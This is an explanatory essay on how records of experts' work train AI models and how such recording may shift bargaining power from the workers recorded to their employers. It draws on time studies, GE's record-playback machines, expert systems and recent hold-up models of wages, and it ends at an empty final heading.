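# Recording Experts to Train AI and the Bargaining Power of the People Recorded

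## What is recorded when experts train an AI system?

AI companies train their models partly on records of skilled people at work. A lawyer drafts an answer for a model to imitate, or a programmer's computer logs every click and keystroke, and whoever holds the records uses them to teach a model some of the same work. Economists, unions and the workers themselves disagree about whether this shifts bargaining power from the people recorded to the owners of the models. Much of the disagreement is about what the records contain and what a model can learn from them.

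The AI systems that experts help train are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of web pages, books and computer code. At that stage, it typically lacks the specialised knowledge that a particular workplace needs (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025, *Labor as Capital*). Developers add that knowledge by training the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of records, many of which come from experts.

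### Four records of one contract review

Suppose a lawyer's client is about to buy some software. The supplier's draft contract caps the supplier's liability at one month's fees but leaves the client's liability uncapped. The lawyer notices this, rewrites the clause to cap both sides' liability at twelve months' fees, and sends the client a short note about the change. A developer can get four kinds of record from this work.

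The plainest is a demonstration, which here means the supplier's draft together with the lawyer's new clause and note. Training on it is imitation learning: the model learns to do what the recorded person did in the same situation. Write s for the situation (the draft, the instructions and whatever the lawyer has written so far) and a for what the lawyer did next (the next word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers θ that fix its behaviour, so as to

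maximise Σ log π_θ(a | s)

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every recorded step. Suppose that at the point where the lawyer wrote "twelve", the model had put 5 percent on "twelve" and 60 percent on "one". Training pushes the 5 percent up, and since probabilities add up to one, something else has to come down.

Demonstrations can also come from a stronger AI model instead of a person. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on a model for Japanese law, graded contract reviews against a checklist. Every openly available model and training recipe tested caught between 17 and 27 percent of the points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus, which also did the grading, caught 47.5 percent. To close the gap, the paper proposes using reviews written by experts or by a stronger model, so lawyers who supply demonstrations may already be competing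 with AI.

For a comparison, the lawyer reads two versions of the clause, A and B, both written by a model, and picks the better one. The developer then trains a separate reward model, which gives each version a score r, until the scores predict the lawyer's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A and B have equal scores, there is an even chance that the lawyer prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73 percent, and if it leads by two, 88 percent. Once the predictions are good enough, the developer has the language model write many new clauses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model to write more like the ones that score well. Through this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the lawyer's choices affect clauses that the lawyer never read.

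Comparisons are also quick to make. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as redrafting an indemnification clause in the client's favour. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one answer against a checklist took 4.7. The researchers had deliberately produced answers at three levels of quality, and the lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order much better than their checklist scores did (an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15). Length may explain some of this result, because the better answers were usually longer, and a follow-up test attributed roughly two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them to length.

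The checklist in that experiment was a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Our lawyer might write three for the liability clause: it caps both sides' liability (weight 8), it sets the cap at twelve months' fees (weight 5), and the note explains the change in plain words (weight 3). A grader, usually another model, marks each criterion as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn those marks into a reward for training:

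r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. An answer that caps both sides' liability and is well explained, but gets the amount wrong, scores (8 + 3) / 16, or about 0.69. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that score higher.

Rubrics used in practice are longer than three lines. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria per question, weighted from −10 to +10, with negative weights for things a good answer should leave out. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) describes a review of a vendor's contract papers that is graded on 73 criteria, one of which checks that the summary states the "total contract value of \$43.2 million". Both sets of criteria were for testing models, but a developer can use the same kind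 of list to train one.

An expert may not have to write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical questions and tested it on health conversations. It scored 34.8 percent when trained with rubrics written by people, 35.9 percent with rubrics another model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0 percent with rubrics written by a model without those answers. Good answers therefore still mattered when a model wrote the rubrics. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether model-written rubrics can also replace human-written ones in fields like law, where experts dispute the reference answers themselves.

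An interaction trace requires no extra work from the lawyer. Software on the work computer logs the clicks, keystrokes, screens and corrections during the review. A developer can treat the log as a series of small demonstrations, each pairing what was on the screen with the lawyer's next click. If the firm's AI assistant drafted the clause and the lawyer rewrote it, the log also contains a comparison in which the lawyer's version is the preferred one. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) give an example from customer support in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*. A worker replaces the assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved hardship exception. The two replies become a preference pair that helps tune the assistant, and the tuning passes into the assistant's successor. Each step makes the worker's contribution harder to trace or remove.

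### How many people it takes

The best-known early use of demonstrations and comparisons together is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for it. The demonstration data covered some 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000. Ranking is efficient because a contractor who puts nine answers in order produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 percent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself. Raters who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

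So a few dozen people's judgments can shape a system that anyone can use. This is limited evidence about the professions, because the contractors had passed a screening test rather than a professional exam such as the bar, and most of the prompts asked for everyday writing. Developers now hire many more people. The startup Mercor alone has found part-time work of this kind for tens of thousands of professionals, with clients that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

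A stronger example is the surgical robot that Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained by imitation in *SRT-H*. They trained it to perform the stage of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery. The situation s was a set of camera images, and the action a was a short stretch of movement by the robot's arms. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings used for training, which comprise about 20 hours and more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Over 5,000 of the demonstrations began with the instruments in a bad position, so that the robot would also learn to recover from mistakes.

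The robot then completed the whole stage on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which were in its training data. People loaded the clips and changed the tools but did not intervene in the operating. Eight is a small sample, since a robot that failed one operation in ten would still get through eight in a row about 43 percent of the time. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the experiment, adds that the robot was nearly 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon, and that tissue outside the body does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

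That account calls the people in the recordings surgeons, but Hansen and colleagues, who made the recordings, identify them as two research assistants with no clinical role. A surgical resident had trained both assistants, one of whom gave about 94 percent of the demonstrations. The robot's makers could therefore train it on the resident's technique without recording the resident operating. At least for a narrow, repeatable procedure, the person recorded need not be the one who spent years acquiring the skill.

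### What the records hold that the expert never wrote down

The assistants did not have to explain in words how hard to pull on a gallbladder. Much skill is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Cullen and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Our lawyer may sense that this supplier will give way on the cap but hold firm on payment dates, without being able to say why. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 American workers, and over 80 percent reported some or a lot of expertise in dealing with clients beyond what their firm's documents and training materials cover.

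A rubric contains only what the lawyer can state in advance. Demonstrations, comparisons and traces may also contain patterns that the lawyer follows without noticing, and a model can pick these up because it trains on what the lawyer did. How much it picks up is hard to measure. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons did better than rubrics partly because they capture tacit judgment. But comparisons also did better among less experienced lawyers, who have less tacit knowledge to express, which fits the simpler explanation that choosing between two answers is easier than scoring one.

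### Hired to make records, or recorded at work

Two lawyers could produce identical records under very different arrangements. One is an expert contractor, a professional whom a company hires temporarily, usually through an intermediary, to produce or grade training data. In its listing *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*, Mercor tells applicants that "your standards and expertise become the rubric" for grading leading models. The contractor knows that the company is paying for the record and agrees to an hourly rate for making it, though a high rate may not amount to bargaining power.

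The other lawyer is an employee, paid a salary to review contracts. The trace is a by-product of that work, and the employer keeps it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried this with its own staff. In April 2026 it announced a tool to log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, saying its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). By mid-September, after protests and an internal leak of the collected data, Meta had suspended the programme (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

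Contractors' and employees' recordings also differ in content. Mercor's terms state that its projects involve no confidential information from any employer or client, so its contractors supply general professional judgment. An employee's trace contains many details about the firm's own clients, systems and habits. Cullen and colleagues argue that AI needs this local knowledge to work well inside a company.

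### Why a record can matter to pay

An hour of a lawyer's time serves one client, but a record of that hour can be used to train many models. Anyone may download and reuse the gallbladder recordings if they credit the source, and Hansen and colleagues suggest combining them with new recordings to teach robots other operations. Rubrics can also be reused. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on a few hundred prompts with expert-curated criteria, going over the prompts five times. The automated grading cost about \$12 in total, and the experts did not have to come back. Records do go out of date as laws and products change.

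Two terms from the economics of bargaining help explain how this could affect the lawyer's salary. An outside option is what a party gets if there is no agreement. Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of what a deal produces, and it depends on both sides' outside options. Suppose the lawyer and a firm can together produce \$300,000 a year. Without a deal, the lawyer could earn \$120,000 elsewhere, and the firm could make \$100,000 with a less experienced replacement. The deal is worth \$80,000 more than their outside options combined. If they split that gain evenly, the lawyer gets \$160,000 and the firm keeps \$140,000.

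| | Lawyer's outside option | Firm's outside option | Gain to split | Lawyer gets | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | \$120,000 | \$100,000 | \$80,000 | \$160,000 | \$140,000 |
| Lawyer receives a better job offer | \$150,000 | \$100,000 | \$50,000 | \$175,000 | \$125,000 |
| Firm finds a better substitute | \$120,000 | \$150,000 | \$30,000 | \$135,000 | \$165,000 |

When the firm finds a better substitute, the lawyer loses \$25,000 a year despite working as well as before. This happens even if the firm still prefers the lawyer and never uses the substitute, because the firm only needs a fallback. A model trained on the lawyer's own contract reviews might be good enough for that.

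## What happened when earlier employers captured workers' skill?

Employers wanted substitutes for their most skilled workers long before they could train a model on a lawyer's contract reviews. Around 1900 they timed workers with stopwatches, and after the Second World War they recorded work on magnetic tape. In the 1970s and 1980s they interviewed workers at length, and programmers turned the interviews into rules. Each method gave employers a record of the workers' skill, though it usually captured less than they had hoped.

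### Stopwatches and instruction cards

As a young man at the Midvale Steel works in Philadelphia, Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, found that the lathe workers had agreed among themselves how fast each job should go. By his estimate, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Taylor and "Scientific Management"*, their pace was about a third of a good day's work. The managers could not easily object because they did not know how long a job had to take. By 1884 Taylor had full authority over the machine shop, and he began timing the men with a stopwatch.

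Taylor later made this into a general programme in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). He described the knowledge that workmen handed down by word of mouth as every tradesman's principal asset, and conceded that foremen knew far less than the men under them did together. He therefore wanted managers to gather this "traditional knowledge", classify it and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae". He did not expect workmen to do this themselves, because a man who found a quicker method would almost inevitably keep it secret so that he could do more work than the others and earn more.

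In a time study, an observer split a job into small movements, such as picking up a casting, clamping it and starting the cut. The observer timed a good worker on each movement, dropped any that looked unnecessary, and added up the rest with an allowance for fatigue and delays. If the movements took 90 seconds, a 20 percent allowance set the standard at about 33 pieces an hour, while a 50 percent allowance set it at about 27. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth added motion study, filming workers to find unnecessary movements. For machine work, Taylor's group ran thousands of metal-cutting experiments and built slide rules from the results. A planner could then use a slide rule to choose the cutting speed, which machinists had previously judged from experience.

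The employer kept these records, which Taylor said filled thousands of pages for one ordinary machine shop. Staff in a planning room used them to write out each worker's task at least a day ahead, including the method and the time allowed. Workers who finished on time earned 30 to 100 percent above their ordinary wages. Taylor's best-known example is a labourer he calls Schmidt, who loaded pig iron at Bethlehem Steel. Schmidt's pay rose from \$1.15 to \$1.85 a day while his load rose from 12½ tons to about 47, so the company's wage cost fell from about 9 cents a ton to about 4. Historians have since disputed parts of the story, and carrying iron takes little skill, but Taylor offered skilled men much the same deal of higher pay for following instructions.

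In August 1911, moulders at Watertown Arsenal, an army works near Boston, went on strike over being timed. Army officers had already tried parts of Taylor's system in the arsenals with almost no resistance, according to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), a Swedish essay on the strike. Then a consultant took a stopwatch into the foundry. A moulder named Joseph Cooney refused to be timed, the arsenal dismissed him, and the other moulders walked out. Their petition called the timing humiliating and un-American. They returned after about a week, once the army had promised an investigation. Nobody had cut the moulders' pay; they objected to the recording itself, as American musicians did in 1942 when they stopped making records.

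A committee of the House of Representatives heard Taylor testify for several days but did not recommend a law. The economist Robert Hoxie then led an inquiry for the federal Commission on Industrial Relations, which published its final report in 1915. He visited 35 shops and consulting firms with one adviser from the management side and one from the unions. His book gave his own conclusions, not the commission's. *Efficiency Methods*, a handbook of the period, described the book as "for the most part very searching criticism".

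Hoxie found a wide gap between Taylor's system on paper and what the shops did. He also found that time studies depended heavily on the observer's judgement, including which worker to time and how large an allowance to add. In the example above, the allowance alone makes a difference of six pieces an hour, and under Taylor's system the employer's side decided the allowance. Hoxie also took seriously the moulders' union's worry that employers could collect craft knowledge, hand it back one small instruction at a time, and replace craftsmen with quickly trained workers.

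In 1915 Congress barred the army and navy from using their budgets to pay any manager who had a government worker timed with a stopwatch, or to pay bonuses on top of regular wages. The ban lasted until 1949. Workers in government arsenals and shipyards kept control of their pace, but they lost the extra pay that Taylor's system offered for giving up that control.

Private employers could continue. Many ran time studies without adopting the rest of the system, and the essay collection *A Mental Revolution* gives this as one reason unions came to dislike the whole movement. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Scientific Management* says that firms that installed the system often ran into problems and sometimes gave it up.

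### Recording a machinist's movements

A stopwatch recorded how long a movement took, but someone still had to make the movement. After 1945, engineers worked out how to record the movement as well. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) describes how General Electric (GE) built one such system, record-playback, and demonstrated it in 1947.

A machinist cut the first part by reading the blueprint and turning the controls by hand. Devices attached to the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape as electrical signals. To make the next part, motors driven by the tape repeated the movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Lawrence Peaslee, one of GE's engineers, noted that the tape also captured adjustments the machinist made without thinking, for example as the cutting tool wore down. The engineers did all the cutting for these early recordings themselves and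 did not tell the union about the project.

With numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for the Air Force and demonstrated in 1952, a programmer worked from the drawing instead of recording a machinist. The programmer imagined each cut in order and wrote the positions and speeds as numbers on a punched tape. Noble compares record-playback to a piano roll made from a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the punched cards of a Jacquard loom, which a designer worked out on graph paper. Companies using record-playback needed a machinist to make the tape for each new part, but numerical control let them give that job to someone in an office who could describe the part in numbers.

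GE shelved record-playback around 1950. Noble argues that managers at GE and elsewhere preferred numerical control largely because it took control of the work from machinists. His view is close to Harry Braverman's thesis that employers deskill jobs by separating planning from doing. GE had lost a bitter strike in 1946 and was trying to regain authority over its shops. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at the company, recalled that numerical control put the machine in management's hands, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" An engineer from a leading machine-tool maker said he wanted the machine to do what he told it to do, not what he did.

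Some of the best technical objections to this explanation are in Noble's own book. When engineers recorded a tape by tracing a template, any error in the template passed into every part. The motors added a small error during recording and another during playback. GE's demonstration model could not yet record slowly and play back fast, and its roughly two hundred electronic tubes worried factory managers. A tape could only repeat what a machinist could do, and the Air Force was beginning to want shapes that no one could cut by hand. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) similarly notes that the first numerically controlled tools cut helicopter rotor parts to a precision that even skilled operators could not readily reach.

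Other critics thought that Noble had neglected economics. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, argued that small workshops bought the machines because they suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, which were too large to be worth making by hand and too small to justify a special machine. Kuttner had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows replied that most of the machines were not in small shops. In a 1983 survey, 60 percent of them were in plants with more than a hundred employees. But Fallows, who admired Noble's research, also doubted that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary essay, the historian Merritt Roe Smith objected to Noble's disregard of economic explanations, and the labour historian David Brody called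 Noble's approach dogmatic.

I think firms adopted numerical control for different reasons in different periods. Boustan and colleagues write that MIT's early machines were too expensive to sell commercially, and that the first buyers were mostly aircraft firms whose government contracts covered their costs. This supports Noble's view that numerical control did not prevail through ordinary competition. The technology spread widely only after Japanese firms designed cheaper, less precise machines in the late 1960s, and price explains much of this later adoption.

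Employers also wanted control. Noble cites a 1969 study of seven Midwestern shops, all of which intended to move as much planning as possible from the shop floor to the office. It is harder to show that the desire for control determined GE's decision, partly because the engineers gave some of the most telling quotations decades later.

Record-playback might not have protected most machinists in any case. GE's engineers promoted it as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists" that would let companies hire cheaper operators for the rest of the work. The recorded machinist would have kept some bargaining power, since each new part needed a new tape, but colleagues who were never recorded could have lost theirs. Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback machines in use in Britain in 1968. Machinists still controlled the work and earned the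 same pay as on ordinary machines. Christenson doubted this would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions to the planning department.

### The pay dispute at Lynn

At its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, GE paid operators of numerically controlled lathes two grades less than operators of ordinary lathes, often for making the same parts. The company reasoned that the tape had taken over the skill. The union replied that operators had to watch the machine constantly, adjust for tool wear and uneven castings, and catch mistakes in new programs, most of which contained at least one.

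The operators filed a complaint in December 1963, without result. In October 1964 they discovered that managers were quietly paying two of them the higher rate to work faster, and they walked out. GE then offered everyone the higher rate if the union would accept new rules on layoffs and transfers, which the union saw as a threat to seniority rights. A plant-wide strike followed in January 1965 and lasted 28 days. The operators won the higher rate, and union members later voted down the new rules.

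During the dispute, a union researcher compared pay on automated lathes at other companies. At some it had stayed the same, and at others it had fallen. The researcher found no pattern in the technology and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend on "the power and skill in negotiations of the locals involved" (the local union branches).

The higher pay rate did not solve GE's production problems. Under pressure from supervisors, operators did only what their job descriptions required, and the scrap rate soared. By 1968 managers had decided the jobs themselves were the problem. They planned a trial in which lathe operators would correct tapes, inspect parts and work without a foreman, for a 10 percent bonus. Noble thinks managers also hoped to learn enough from these operators to eventually do without most of them, which would have made the trial a second attempt to capture their skill.

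Evidence from the wider economy also suggests that unions protected workers. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2025), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing*, compared metalworking industries with different exposure to computer-controlled tools between 1970 and 2007. More exposed industries became more productive and employed fewer production workers. In a 2024 draft, Boustan and colleagues found that union members were shielded from the job losses. In their 2022 draft, they also estimated that when an industry's exposure rose by ten percentage points, the annual earnings of its workers who had not finished high school fell by about 6 percent. They inferred exposure from the kinds of tools each industry used in 1958 and later trade in each kind, because nobody had counted the computerised machines each industry bought.

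### Interviewing the specialist

In the 1970s computer scientists turned to skills that leave no movement to record, such as diagnosing an illness. They built expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program for serious bacterial infections, contained several hundred. In simplified form, one said that if a bloodstream infection had no other known source, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there was evidence of strength 0.7 for a microbe called Bacteroides. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.4, the program combined them:

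0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

In a 1979 test, outside specialists judged 65 percent of MYCIN's treatment recommendations acceptable. The five Stanford specialists who took the same test scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. But hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care.

To get such rules, a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote rules for what the specialist seemed to be doing, ran the program on past cases and showed the specialist its mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote the field, called this step the field's bottleneck. By a common estimate, an interviewer got the equivalent of two to five rules a day, so a program with 150 rules needed 30 to 75 days of a specialist's time. Specialists often left out steps that had become automatic for them, or gave the textbook version of a decision they made some other way.

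One of the best-known cases is that of Aldo Cimino, who worked for Campbell Soup for more than forty years. He was the expert its plants called when they could not fix the giant cookers that sterilise canned soup. As he neared retirement, engineers from Texas Instruments interviewed him over several months in 1984 and 1985 and produced a program of about 150 rules. Campbell kept the program, which its plants could run on personal computers. Cimino had little to lose because he was leaving anyway. The people who might lose were younger employees who could have spent years developing the same expertise, and the engineers did not interview them. That may be one reason why there was no strike like the one at Watertown.

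The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing the people who built these systems, beginning in the late 1980s. These knowledge engineers spoke of "extracting" knowledge, as though it were a substance in the expert's head. They preferred interviewing people to watching them work, often relied on a single expert, and tended to blame the expert when an interview went badly. Forsythe argued that this approach left out much of what makes people competent, including knowing whom to ask and noticing when a case is unusual. The systems could then fail abruptly on problems that a beginner would have handled with common sense.

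Upkeep was another problem. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included all the necessary parts, and it saved the company millions of dollars a year. But the products kept changing, and by 1987 XCON's maintainers expected about half of its more than 6,000 rules to change each year.

T. Grandon Gill traced commercial expert systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that only about a third were still thriving by 1992. Most of the others had met their technical and economic goals but faltered because users did not accept them, the developers left, or the company's priorities changed. Companies that had written down their specialists' knowledge still needed people to maintain it.

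### What carries over to models that learn

Today's models avoid some of these weaknesses. A record-playback tape repeated a fixed series of movements, even when the metal was harder or the tool more worn than during the recording. A model trained by imitation can respond to cases that differ somewhat from the recorded ones. Nobody has to write the skill down as rules, which removes much of Feigenbaum's bottleneck and the months of interviews that went with it.

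Forsythe's criticism also applies to a log of a lawyer's clicks and keystrokes, which misses, for example, the phone call in which a colleague mentioned that a supplier was short of cash. Companies also need fresh examples of good work to keep learned models up to date, so they still depend on people who can do the work well. Whether this helps the original workers depends on who gets the job. At Lynn, GE first hired programmers with little or no experience of machining, and only later moved machinists into programming.

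Pay can also fall before anyone knows how much skill a machine has captured. GE set the lower rate at Lynn because it believed the tape had made the operators' skill unnecessary. It was wrong, but the operators had to strike for 28 days to get the rate changed.

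## Why can a recording weaken the person recorded?

GE overestimated what its tapes could do at Lynn. Cullen and colleagues work out what happens to pay when an employer does capture its workers' skill. Their September 2025 draft gives the full theory, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, which summarises a March 2026 draft, describes the same mechanism.

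### Two periods of work

The theory has one firm, several workers and two periods, which stand for the present and the future. In each period the firm bargains with each worker separately over a wage. Each worker then decides how much of their knowledge to put into the job, does the work and gets paid. During the first period the firm also records the work, and by the second it owns an AI trained on the recordings.

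A worker's skill, θ, is the most that worker can produce in a period. (In the training formula earlier, θ stood for a model's parameters.) The worker's contribution, k, is what they actually put in, up to θ. A lawyer who senses that a supplier will give way on the liability cap, but drafts a standard clause anyway, contributes less than θ. The firm cannot demand a particular k in a contract, because it does not know what the lawyer knows until it has recorded the lawyer. So it agrees to a wage that does not depend on k.

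The quality of the AI is α(k), where k is now the list of all workers' contributions. It measures what the AI would produce in a post that the firm left empty or gave to an inexperienced person using the AI. If nobody contributes, α is zero, and extra contributions never make the AI worse.

With an agent like colleague.skill, some of a job's work could continue while the job is vacant. According to Qu and Han's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market*, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, built it from his team's records in workplace apps, hoping to preserve what the team knew. It could automate weekly reports, carry out workflows and review code.

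The second-period wage comes from comparing what happens with and without a deal. If the firm and the worker agree, the post produces θ, or α if the AI is better than the worker. If they do not agree, the firm still gets α from the AI, and the worker gets nothing, since Cullen and colleagues assume that there is no other job to go to. The gain from agreeing is therefore θ − α, or zero if the AI is better. If the worker's share of the gain is γ, the wage is

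w₂ = γ · max(θ − α(k), 0)

Suppose three workers each produce 100 and receive half of the gain (γ = 0.5). Without AI, each earns 50. Now suppose the AI's quality is 0.2 times the sum of the workers' first-period contributions. If all three contributed fully, its quality is 0.2 × 300 = 60, and the wage falls to 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20. If the AI learns twice as well, at 0.4 times the sum, it produces 120, more than a worker does, and the wage falls to zero.

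| | AI's output in an empty post | Total output | Each worker's wage | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 300 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.2 times the sum | 60 | 300 | 20 | 240 |
| 0.4 times the sum | 120 | 360 | 0 | 360 |

In the middle row, the AI does no work. The three workers still produce all 300, and the only change is that 90 moves from them to the firm, because the firm could now manage without any one of them. Productivity figures would not show this shift. In the bottom row, the AI adds 60 to output, but the firm keeps that too, and a real firm would probably lay off the workers.

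*A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (Gausen, Mitra and Lindley, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that search and summarise what an organisation's staff have written. It adds that workers who get answers from such a system may have less contact with one another, which makes it harder for them to organise. The theory leaves out this effect, which in the formula would lower γ as well as raising α.

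### Why the firm cannot just promise to keep paying

Being recorded can weaken a worker's bargaining position because the firm already has the recording when they negotiate the next wage. Economists call this a hold-up problem. One side has to contribute before the other settles what it will pay, and cannot take the contribution back. In the textbook case, a supplier builds a factory beside its only customer, which then demands a lower price.

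A promise to pay 50 in the second period, regardless of what the AI can do, would solve the problem. Cullen and colleagues rule this out because firms cannot guarantee lifetime employment and workers cannot bind themselves indefinitely. That assumption is reasonable for most American employees who negotiate alone, but less so where a union contract fixes wages for several years. Even then, the firm can bargain harder once the contract expires.

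The worker can respond by holding back knowledge. In the example with 0.2, a worker who contributes nothing in the first period leaves the AI at 40 instead of 60, and later earns 30 instead of 20. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the worker loses by hiding knowledge, such as by keeping poor notes or using channels the firm does not monitor. It also depends on colleagues. If they have already shown the AI most of what it needs, one more person's silence protects very little, so each worker who contributes openly gives the others less reason to hold back.

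Cullen and colleagues prove that the firm and every worker can end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. Their proof applies when workers can hide what they know completely and for free, every contribution improves the AI, the AI never outperforms a worker, and both the firm and the workers have some bargaining power. Each worker then does better by hiding, whatever the others do. In an example with three workers, all three contribute nothing in the first period, so the firm has nothing to sell and nothing to train on. Over two periods, each worker earns 50 instead of the 100 they would have earned without the AI, and the firm makes 150 instead of 300. The firm would gain if it could credibly commit not to train on its workers' records.

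That result is an extreme case, since nobody can do nothing for a whole period and keep their job. If workers cannot hide what they know, as may be true for a call-centre worker on a recorded line, they cannot protect themselves and the firm gains. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that for someone who works through an AI assistant, withholding knowledge may mean giving up the tools the job depends on. The theory also assumes that workers don't use the knowledge they hide. But a lawyer who settles a difficult point by telephone leaves almost no record and may still get the client a good contract, in which case the firm loses training data without losing output. Cullen and colleagues' survey experiment tests whether workers would hold back at all.

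Paying in instalments is another way to avoid hold-up. Kuang, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers*, study an expert whom a firm asks to train a novice who may later take some of the expert's work. Courts cannot check how much the expert taught, so neither side can rely on a contract. The firm has no reason to pay once the expert has taught everything, and the expert has no reason to teach once the firm has paid in full.

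Under the arrangement that is best for the firm, the expert first teaches a lot for free. Once the firm sees the result, it pays the expert exactly what that teaching will cost them in future income, and the expert teaches a little more. The firm keeps paying only because it wants more teaching, so the expert never teaches everything unless both sides are very patient. Kuang and colleagues compare this to the joint venture that General Motors and the Chinese carmaker SAIC began in 1997. SAIC launched its own brand in 2006, but General Motors was still withholding some of its key technology in 2012.

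In this arrangement the expert still only breaks even, and the firm takes the whole gain. The expert also needs to control the pace. A contractor who writes demonstrations in batches can stop between them, but an employee whose computer logs every keystroke has no such chance to stop. Experts about to retire have less to fear, and in an extension of the theory they teach everything before they leave. This fits the case of Aldo Cimino at Campbell Soup.

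The effect of a recording also depends on whether it stays behind when the person leaves. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace, such as a stock-photo site, that trains an image generator on its sellers' work. In the model, a seller who quits takes their training data with them, which makes the generator worse. If the site pays nothing for the data, it has to leave each seller enough sales to make staying worthwhile, even as the generator improves.

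If the site has to share the generator's revenue, it can keep sellers without protecting their sales. The seller with the weaker pictures then sells none, stays only to supply training data, and earns more than before. An employer that owns its logs is under no such pressure to share revenue or protect the lawyer's work, because it keeps the lawyer's record whether or not the lawyer stays. Cullen and colleagues start with this arrangement, then consider records that workers own individually or collectively.

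### When the firm pays in advance

Workers who know what the recording is for can ask for more money before it happens. How much they get depends on whether the firm could build the AI without them. Suppose the AI is worth 60 in each of the three posts, but learns everything from one expert. The firm keeps 240 in the second period if it hires the expert in the first, and 150 if it doesn't, because it then has no AI. Hiring the expert is therefore worth 100 to the firm in ordinary work and 90 in later gains. The expert loses 30, because their second-period wage falls from 50 to 20.

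The expert and the firm together gain 100 + 90 − 30 = 160. The expert's first-period wage is half of that, 80, plus 30 for the lost wages, or 110. Over both periods the expert earns 130, which is 30 more than without AI. The two colleagues cannot ask for anything extra, because the AI does not need their records. Each earns 50 in the first period and 20 in the second. Together they lose 60, which the expert and the firm split.

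The same bargaining formula gives different results when the AI learns in other ways. The AI is worth 60 in every row below that has one. The figures assume that workers cannot hide anything and that both periods count equally.

| How the AI learns | Who | First-period wage | Second-period wage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Each worker | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| From one expert only | The expert | 110 | 20 | 130 |
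| From one expert only | Each colleague | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| By adding up all three records | Each worker | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| By copying the best of three equal workers | Each worker | 50 | 20 | 70 |

In the last row, the firm can lose any one of the three records and still have an AI worth 60, so it pays nothing extra for any of them. Each worker loses 30 despite understanding what is happening. A worker with no colleagues would break even, earning 80 in the first period and 20 in the second, because the firm would have to pay for all the damage the record does. In a larger team, most of the harm to a worker comes from other people's records.

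Cullen and colleagues assume that workers' records are substitutes, meaning that each one adds less when the firm already has the others. This assumption seems right for a call centre, where hundreds of people handle the same complaints. It may be wrong for a small team in which one person understands the tax rules, another the client and a third the software. If the AI needed all three records to work, each person could bargain like the expert in the table, and the firm would have to pay so much in the first period that it would be better off not building the AI.

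### People who were never recorded

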